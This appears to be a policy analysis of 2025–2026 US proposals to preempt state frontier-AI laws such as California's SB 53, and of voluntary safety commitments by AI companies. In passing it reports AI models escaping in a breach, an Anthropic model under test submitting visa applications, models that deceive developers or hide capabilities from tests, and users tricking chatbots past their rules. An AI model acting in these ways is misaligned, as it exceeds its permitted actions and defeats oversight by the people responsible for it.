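In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws without imposing federal duties in their place. A clause in a budget bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI, and negotiators later offered five years as a compromise, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, a legal analysis of the proposals that followed, that the clause would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

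Trump's executive order, issued five months later, put direct pressure on states through lawsuits and funding. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, set up a team of lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The memo quoted Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list.

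The lawyers first targeted Colorado, the only state whose law the order had named. That law required companies to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appeared to be the government's first attempt to void a state AI law since the order. Colorado's legislature has since replaced the law with one that Bullock calls less onerous and friendlier to business. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure for a change, but efforts to amend the law had already begun.

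The case offers little guidance on SB 53. The Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintentional differences in outcomes between races and sexes, and SB 53 has no such rule. The department did not argue that federal AI law overrode Colorado's, because there was none to cite. The government could argue instead that SB 53 places too heavy a burden on interstate commerce, which courts can consider even when Congress has not acted. But in 2023 the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win by letting California keep its rules on pork sold in the state, even though nearly all of that pork comes from farms elsewhere.

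The threat to withhold money has not stopped the three states that regulate frontier developers from enacting AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, Illinois followed in July 2026, and California's governor signed more AI laws in September.

### The Great American AI Act

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to displace state AI rules, which the order could not do. In its framework, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, and would still control their own use of AI.

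The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June combined a three-year ceiling with substantial federal duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says it would ban state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The binding clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, and the word "targeting" appears only in the findings that introduce the clause.

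Courts have never interpreted "specifically regulating" in a preemption clause, so nobody can be sure how many state laws the draft would displace. Some commentators think it would displace only the three state laws on frontier safety and others like them. Bullock expects courts to consider what a law does as well as how the state worded it. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law about chatbots for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock also expects the draft to displace a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

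The sponsors themselves listed state laws beyond the three frontier laws. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, says the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The document describes the three frontier laws as "federalized", but the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

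### What the June draft would do to SB 53

The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training, testing and deciding whether the model is safe to release. States could still regulate anything that happens "upon or after" deployment. SB 53 covers both periods, so a court would probably have to decide duty by duty which parts of it the draft would displace.

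| Duty under SB 53 | Would the ban displace it? | What the draft offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Almost certainly | A similar duty, due a year after enactment |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Unclear, because the report accompanies release | A similar duty, for developers with revenue above $50 million |
| Report critical safety incidents | Probably, for incidents before release | A broader duty, once the federal government opens a channel for reports |
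| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Unclear | A channel for such reports, but no duty to send any |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Partly | A ban on knowing falsehoods in reports on new models |
| Protect safety staff who warn of a catastrophic danger when no law is broken | Unclear, because this is a rule about employment | Nothing |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel | Unclear, for the same reason | Nothing |

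The entry on internal use is unclear because the draft defines deployment in two ways. The general definition requires a developer to make the model available to a third party. The definition that applies to the ban says only "available for use", which could include use by the company's own staff. If it does, California could keep requiring its summaries. Otherwise, that requirement would lapse and no federal duty would replace it, although outside auditors would still review how the company manages its risks.

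Staff would lose some protection even though the draft has its own whistleblower section. That section covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and awards double back pay. But it protects only people who report a violation of federal law, so an engineer who warned of a lawful but dangerous experiment would have to rely on state law. Trahan's office listed whistleblower protection as a subject that belongs at the federal level, which suggests that the sponsors expected the draft to displace the state's version.

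The draft would exempt developers with less than $50 million in revenue from all its duties, while SB 53's duty to report incidents has no revenue minimum.

The dates create another gap. Suppose the president signs the draft on 1 July 2027:

- 1 July 2027: The ban takes effect, and California can no longer enforce the framework duty.
- 28 December 2027: The federal channel for incident reports has to be open by this date, 180 days after enactment.
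- 1 July 2028: Large developers have to publish their federal frameworks.
- 1 July 2030: The ban and the federal duties both expire, unless Congress renews them.

For the first of the three years, no statute written for frontier AI would require a developer to have a safety framework or to follow the one it had. Preemption would make SB 53 unenforceable without repealing it, so California could probably enforce it again in 2030. Meanwhile, the state attorney general's suit against OpenAI could go ahead, because the draft would not preempt general laws such as those on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

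The draft is stricter than SB 53 on several points. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months, while SB 53 requires no audits. It would also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks. Bullock approves of California's light-touch approach but considers it a downside that companies can comply with uninformative documents, as xAI does with a framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

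The draft would also close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed, by making the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. Under these rules, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the breach if one of its escaped models had exceeded the compute threshold. The draft drops SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers, but makes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" reportable. Read literally, that would include every time a user tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules, and the government would receive far more reports than it could study.

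Fines would stay at $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation, a question SB 53 leaves to the courts. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the daily rule could also cap fines, since state laws might allow several for a single day. For a breach that lasts weeks, the certainty of a daily count probably matters more than the cap.

Under the draft, auditors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft punishes developers who fail to hire an auditor or hand over records, but Bullock finds no clear penalty for ignoring the auditor's advice.

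### The FRONTIER Act

Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors never introduced the draft and instead introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from regulating three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at closely related laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill has no whistleblower section and does not bar states from protecting whistleblowers, so the protections for staff in California's SB 53 would survive.

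The new bill fixes other problems too. It requires developers to summarize the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the government accepts. They would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, which is clearer than SB 53's undefined "discovery". The bill restores the deception category and drops the vague one about failed safeguards. It would also treat a model that gives a criminal group expert help with a "cyber weapon" as a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 does not seem to do.

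The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. The company could challenge a final order in court. It would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for violating an order. No other part of the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by other means.

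However, the limit on state laws would have no end date, and in one respect it covers more than the federal duties do. Developers would have to report incidents to the federal government only if they involved models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but states could not require reports of safety incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the threshold. Anthropic would have no federal duty to report incidents involving those models, and a state that imposed one would probably lose in court. The Commerce Department could not extend the federal duty to them, because the bill lets it raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

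There would again be a gap before federal duties begin, because frameworks would be due a year after enactment while the bar on state laws has no delayed start. It is also unclear which state laws the bar covers, because it forbids states to enforce laws that impose "new" obligations. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, though the sponsors' summary would weaken that argument.

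### SB 53's clause on federal standards

California's SB 53 provides a way for federal incident-reporting rules to displace the state's own, even if Congress never preempts them. The California Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules or stricter, and that is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard then complies with California's reporting rules by meeting the federal ones. The clause does not cover SB 53's provisions on safety frameworks or whistleblowers.

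This could spare companies duplicate paperwork without reducing safety. If the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules had been a floor, Cal OES could easily have accepted them, since they are at least as strict as California's in every category of incident.

The clause could weaken the requirements on developers in three situations. First, the federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state could lose information it now receives. Second, "substantially equivalent" allows trade-offs, so Cal OES might accept a standard like the June draft's, which is broader overall but has no category for deception. Third, a federal agency could weaken its standard after California had accepted it. Cal OES would then have to withdraw its approval, but developers could follow the weaker version until it did.

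Companies can normally ignore federal guidance. Under SB 53, however, a developer that chose to follow designated federal guidance and then failed to would violate California law, so the voluntary standard would become binding on any developer that opted in.

### Proposals since September and the midterms

Three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have discussed a broader duty than either House text contains. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests. A duty of care would give courts a standard for judging a developer's conduct, and SB 53 mostly lacks such a standard.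 Without a text, it is impossible to tell which state laws the bill would displace in exchange.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Both terms are weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, under which the government licenses the evaluators of the largest developers and can suspend a model before a judge has ruled. But Anthropic's bill is stricter in having a lower compute threshold, 10^25 operations. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

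House plans from November 2026 would instead keep stronger state laws in force, making federal law a minimum standard.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties for developers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Ceiling on most AI laws for ten years, later five | None | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| Executive order of December 2025 | None without a court ruling | None | The three frontier laws remain in place |
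| Great American AI Act | Three-year ceiling on laws about model development | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Permanent ceiling on three subjects | The same, plus emergency orders | Referred to two House committees in July |
| Senate talks | Would override state laws, extent unknown | Duty of care, with a power to block models | No text published when news of the talks broke |
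| Anthropic's bill | Would override some state laws | Outside evaluation, with blocking by court order | Under revision |
| House plans of November | Floor | Not settled | Not yet law |

Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and choose the committee chairs, and Cruz will lose his power to decide when the Senate Commerce Committee votes on a bill. That improves the prospects of a federal floor. But any bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Trump has spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws.

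### How much the state laws conflict

The usual argument for preemption is that companies can't follow dozens of different rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the need for uniformity among the sponsors' reasons for the June draft. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* asks whether preempting state laws would leave enough room to address other AI issues.

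State laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking another, and the three frontier laws contain no obvious example. Where their deadlines or required levels of detail differ, a developer can follow the strictest version. Illinois's audit and the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require add costs, but complying with them breaks no rule elsewhere. Bullock calls the three states' transparency provisions "substantially identical".

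New York's and California's laws may diverge, because New York's new oversight office can write its own rules and California's legislators may change their definitions after the state's first yearly review. If New York lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 operations and California did not, a developer would have to report on more models in New York but could still obey both states. State laws would truly conflict if, for example, one state required a company to publish its test results and another required it to keep them secret.

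Laws on chatbots, hiring and training data vary much more from state to state, so the complaint about a patchwork is stronger for them. But the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place and preempt the state laws that are most alike.

A better argument for preemption is that developers train one model for the whole country, so the strictest state effectively sets the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote there. This matters little while state laws mostly require companies to publish documents and file reports, but it would matter far more if a state banned the release of dangerous models, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

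### What a federal law would have to replace

The federal government also has experts, classified information and powers that no state can match. Bullock argues that it needs time to build capacity before AI poses a serious threat to national security. As an example of what happens without a law, Bullock cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls on 12 June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Officials used a power not designed for AI, and Anthropic had no hearing. The FRONTIER Act would have required a written justification and given Anthropic a chance to respond.

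This is a strong case for a federal law, but not for stopping states from regulating. Congress could establish audits and emergency powers as a federal minimum and leave SB 53 in place. Preemption is partly a political compromise. Obernolte had long sought it and spent months looking for a Democrat who would support it, and Trahan accepted it in exchange for federal oversight.

Opponents think the drawbacks of preemption outweigh its benefits. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake" because states have acted on technology while Congress stalled. Three states have indeed passed frontier safety laws while Congress has produced only drafts, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. If a federal ceiling took effect and the Commerce Department enforced its duties weakly,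 states could not impose stricter ones. Both House texts let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, which reduces the risk of weak enforcement but doesn't allow a state to respond to a new danger.

Bullock concludes that the June draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable. He would accept replacing each state duty with an equivalent federal one. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that than the June draft did, and two amendments would bring it closer still. The first would end state duties only when their federal replacements begin, which would remove the year without a framework. The second would limit the bar on state incident reporting to models that the federal duty covers, leaving the rest to the states.

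## What companies have promised the government

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so federal officials have relied mainly on promises from developers. Since July 2023, companies have made promises to two presidents, foreign governments and a small testing office in the Commerce Department. A promise's value depends on who signed it, exactly what they promised and by when, who checks compliance, what the public can see, and what happens if a company breaks it.

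| Promises | Who signed | What they promised | By when | Who checks | What is published | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies in July, eight more in September | Eight measures, including safety tests before release | No dates | Nobody named | Companies' own reports on their models | No stated penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, with others joining later | A safety framework, and no release of a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | February 2025 for the frameworks | Nobody named | The frameworks | No stated penalty |
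| CAISI testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Access to models before and after release | No announced schedule | CAISI tests the models it receives | Nothing at present | Nothing, because the agreements are not legally binding |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409, August 2026 | No public list | Access to the most capable closed models | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Officials from several agencies | Nothing | No penalty in the order |
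| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal check on them, an outside audit, board oversight | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for the first steps | The company's staff, its auditor and its board | No announced duty to publish audits | No stated penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No dates | Outside testers, in cases the signers consider appropriate | Shared alerts, which need not be public | No reported penalty |

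### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments:

1. Test models for dangers before release, using staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft.
4. Give outsiders a way to report flaws.
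5. Develop watermarks or similar methods to identify AI-generated audio and images.
6. Report publicly on what their models can do and where they fall short.
7. Prioritize research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first commitment set no minimum standard for the tests and did not require a company to hold back a model, whatever the results. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press reported at the time that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight without settling who would audit them or hold them accountable. Commitments that referred to particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market.

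The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Federal regulations have not replaced them, so the promises arguably still stand. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the second group of signers, which included Nvidia and IBM.

Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*, a law firm's client note, predicted that the White House commitments would feature prominently in international talks. The next large set of commitments came out of such talks, at a summit Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the 16 signers included companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, among them China's Zhipu.ai. No single government could have imposed the same terms on all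 of them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

The Seoul commitments went further than the 2023 ones in two ways. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, so anyone could check whether it had met the deadline. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits in its framework. But each company set its own limits and only had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

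A deadline matters because without one it is hard to say that a company has broken its promise. At an earlier summit in 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's testing institute pre-release access. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

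The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is looser than the Seoul commitments. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. Each signer decides where outside testing is "appropriate", so a company could commission none and still say it had kept its commitment.

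### CAISI's testing agreements

The Commerce Department's testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement from the institute's parent agency, NIST, says the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their release and suggest safety improvements. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

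The Trump administration kept the arrangement, renamed the center CAISI and extended the testing to more companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated theirs. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the testers versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that the tests show what a model could do if someone got past its protections.

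This is more than any state law provides. California's SB 53 gives officials documents about models, while CAISI's staff can use the models themselves. However, the two announcements don't define what counts as a major new model or set a minimum number of days for testing. If the testers find something dangerous, they can only advise the company, which can still release the model.

The center is also weak. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, who was out within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

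The center has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report there informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said three senior officials would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

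Critics of the move fear the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Both could happen, but as long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders will not be able to tell whether anyone has changed its conclusions.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route for federal testing on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it would make US companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with four steps:

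1. The government develops classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners".
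4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date trusted partners receive the model, although most accounts describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March, the government's access could begin on 30 January, 44 days before the public's.

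The order bars treating this process as authority to require a license or approval. A company can decline to take part, or take part and release its model regardless of what the testers find. The threshold also depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not meet it.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework that developers would use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

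The public knows about the framework only from people the White House briefed. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The government would keep the models it reviews in high-security environments and log everyone who uses them.

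Axios' sources also said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not say whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, which no state law does.

Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, mainly because officials lose the chance to test American open models before release. If someone finds a danger later, the developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas it could withdraw a closed model. Nolan points out that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials. That matters less, because Chinese companies would be unlikely to volunteer and officials can download and test their models without permission.

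The secrecy drew objections from left and right. Twenty-eight groups, including Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump in September to release the framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups accept that officials may need to withhold some portions. They argue that Congress needs the rest to write a good law, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan's readers to expect a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret. Representative Lori Trahan said oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

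Classifying the test questions makes sense because a developer that knew them could train its model to hide what it can do, and a hostile government could learn what the NSA looks for. These reasons do not justify classifying the definition of a covered model, the list of agencies that review it, or what happens after a bad result.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 concerns how a developer manages itself rather than what it shows the government. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page document's four points:

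1. *Internal controls:* The company monitors each model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. *An internal check:* A team confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. *An outside check:* An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
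4. *Board oversight:* An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which one group manages a risk, others check its work and all of them report to the board. Under the accord, a director outside management should hear of weaknesses like the poor monitoring that two OpenAI employees reported before the Hugging Face breach. The accord also goes further than California's SB 53, which requires no outside audit.

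The agreement is weak where it leaves decisions to the companies. Its six signers announced no standard that an auditor must apply and no level of risk at which a company must stop. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, did not sign this one. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

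Trump gave the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't fine a company that fails to report an incident.

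The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to do its work. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Clayton may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The self-regulatory organization for US stockbrokers can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires nearly all brokers to belong. An AI developer could leave a similar body and keep operating as before, unless Congress made membership compulsory.

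### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates given in a White House statement. SpaceX appears there in place of xAI, which it owns.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
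- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make the accord easier to check. A company that can't name its auditor on 1 January 2027 will have missed a deadline, whereas in October nobody could have shown that a signer was late.

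But the companies have no deadline for completing an audit or putting the technical controls into practice. A developer could hire an audit firm on 31 December, schedule its report for 2028 and still meet every existing deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" of model behavior that the controls will cover, and that missing a deadline carries no clear penalty.

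Each company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due, so the two may sign a contract before either knows what the auditor will measure. The board committee may then hold its first review before the auditor has any findings, relying on what management tells it. Later meetings could correct this, but the companies have not committed to a date for a second one.

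The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This should save time, since officials won't need to have the same discussion six times. It could also make it harder for them to notice if one company is doing much less than the others.

### When the government is also a customer

Lawyers who advise the industry doubt that companies can treat federal testing as optional. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says Executive Order 14409 is "voluntary in form" but has mandatory implications. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider building the 30 days into their release schedules, and says the framework could become a basis for firmer federal oversight.

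A program is fully voluntary if a company that declines to take part ends up no worse off than if the program had never existed. That outcome is doubtful when the officials asking for access also buy the company's products, control its exports and decide whether to investigate it.

Suppose a developer has federal contracts worth $600 million a year, and a voluntary 30-day review would delay a product that earns $2 million a day. The review would cost the company $60 million. If refusing raised the chance of losing a year of those contracts by 10 percentage points, it would have the same expected cost. If the increase were larger, the company would save money by volunteering, even if no official had ever threatened it. A startup with no federal business would have no contracts to lose by refusing.

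The government has shown that it will use such powers. In early 2026, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In June, the Commerce Department's use of export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. The first dispute was over the terms of military use, not safety tests, but any developer deciding whether to refuse a review would have both cases in mind.

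Federal contractors are also less free to discuss their government work privately with Congress. On 20 November, Trump ordered them to notify the White House "immediately" of congressional requests about their communications or work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. If a committee asked a developer with federal contracts what happened in a federal review of its model, the developer would have to tell the White House, which could then decide how to respond to the committee.

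Informal pressure can make a promise more effective, because a company that fears losing contracts has a reason to keep its word. But the company also loses protections that a law would provide. Under a statute, it would know what it must do, its competitors would face the same rules, and it could challenge a decision in court. An official who is displeased with a company does not have to give a reason, and the reason may have nothing to do with safety. Agencies can face pressure too, since one that depends on a company's model may be reluctant to announce that the model is unsafe.

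### The case for voluntary arrangements

Supporters of the accord think it has value beyond standing in for a law that Congress can't pass. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

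One advantage of the voluntary commitments is speed. The six companies had dates for their first steps 65 days after signing, while Congress has debated frontier AI for years without passing a statute. If outside audits begin in early 2027, that will be about a year before the Illinois law requires them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said after the signing that "this is a start", Duball reports.

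Critics can answer that companies that sign quickly may still be slow to act. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised to have outside experts test their models. More than three years later, the same four companies are promising to hire outside auditors. The new promise goes further, because an audit of a company's controls is broader than a test of one model. But the 2023 promises did not say who would audit the companies, and the accord still lets each company choose.

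The next argument is that developers understand their models better than outsiders do. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because "they're very complex". Developers do know best where their safeguards are weak, and they may speak more openly to officials who can't fine them. In 2023, developers asked for a White House meeting on cybersecurity threats.

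Developers' knowledge of their own models is a good reason to work closely with them, but not to let them judge their own safety. The Associated Press compares AI with cars. The government crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards, even though carmakers know their own cars best. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that federal staff can learn to test AI models too. Their main constraint is money, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to increase CAISI's funding.

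Supporters also value the freedom to adjust. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that the worst approach would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and regulate on that basis. This is their strongest argument, as SB 53's aging compute threshold shows.

A law doesn't have to specify every detail. Congress could require audits and let an agency update the standards, as it does for many other industries. Some requirements would also stay useful as models change. For example, the government will still want to know when a model has broken into somebody else's computers. Companies can weaken their voluntary commitments as well as improve them, and several have weakened their own safety frameworks.

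Kupor and other officials believe that audits and reports to boards can rival government oversight because securities law gives them consequences. Directors could face a serious lawsuit if they receive a bad audit and let the company tell investors that all is well, so the board committee has a reason to read the reports carefully. The threat of a lawsuit does less for the public, because investors have little to sue over when a company says little about its audits.

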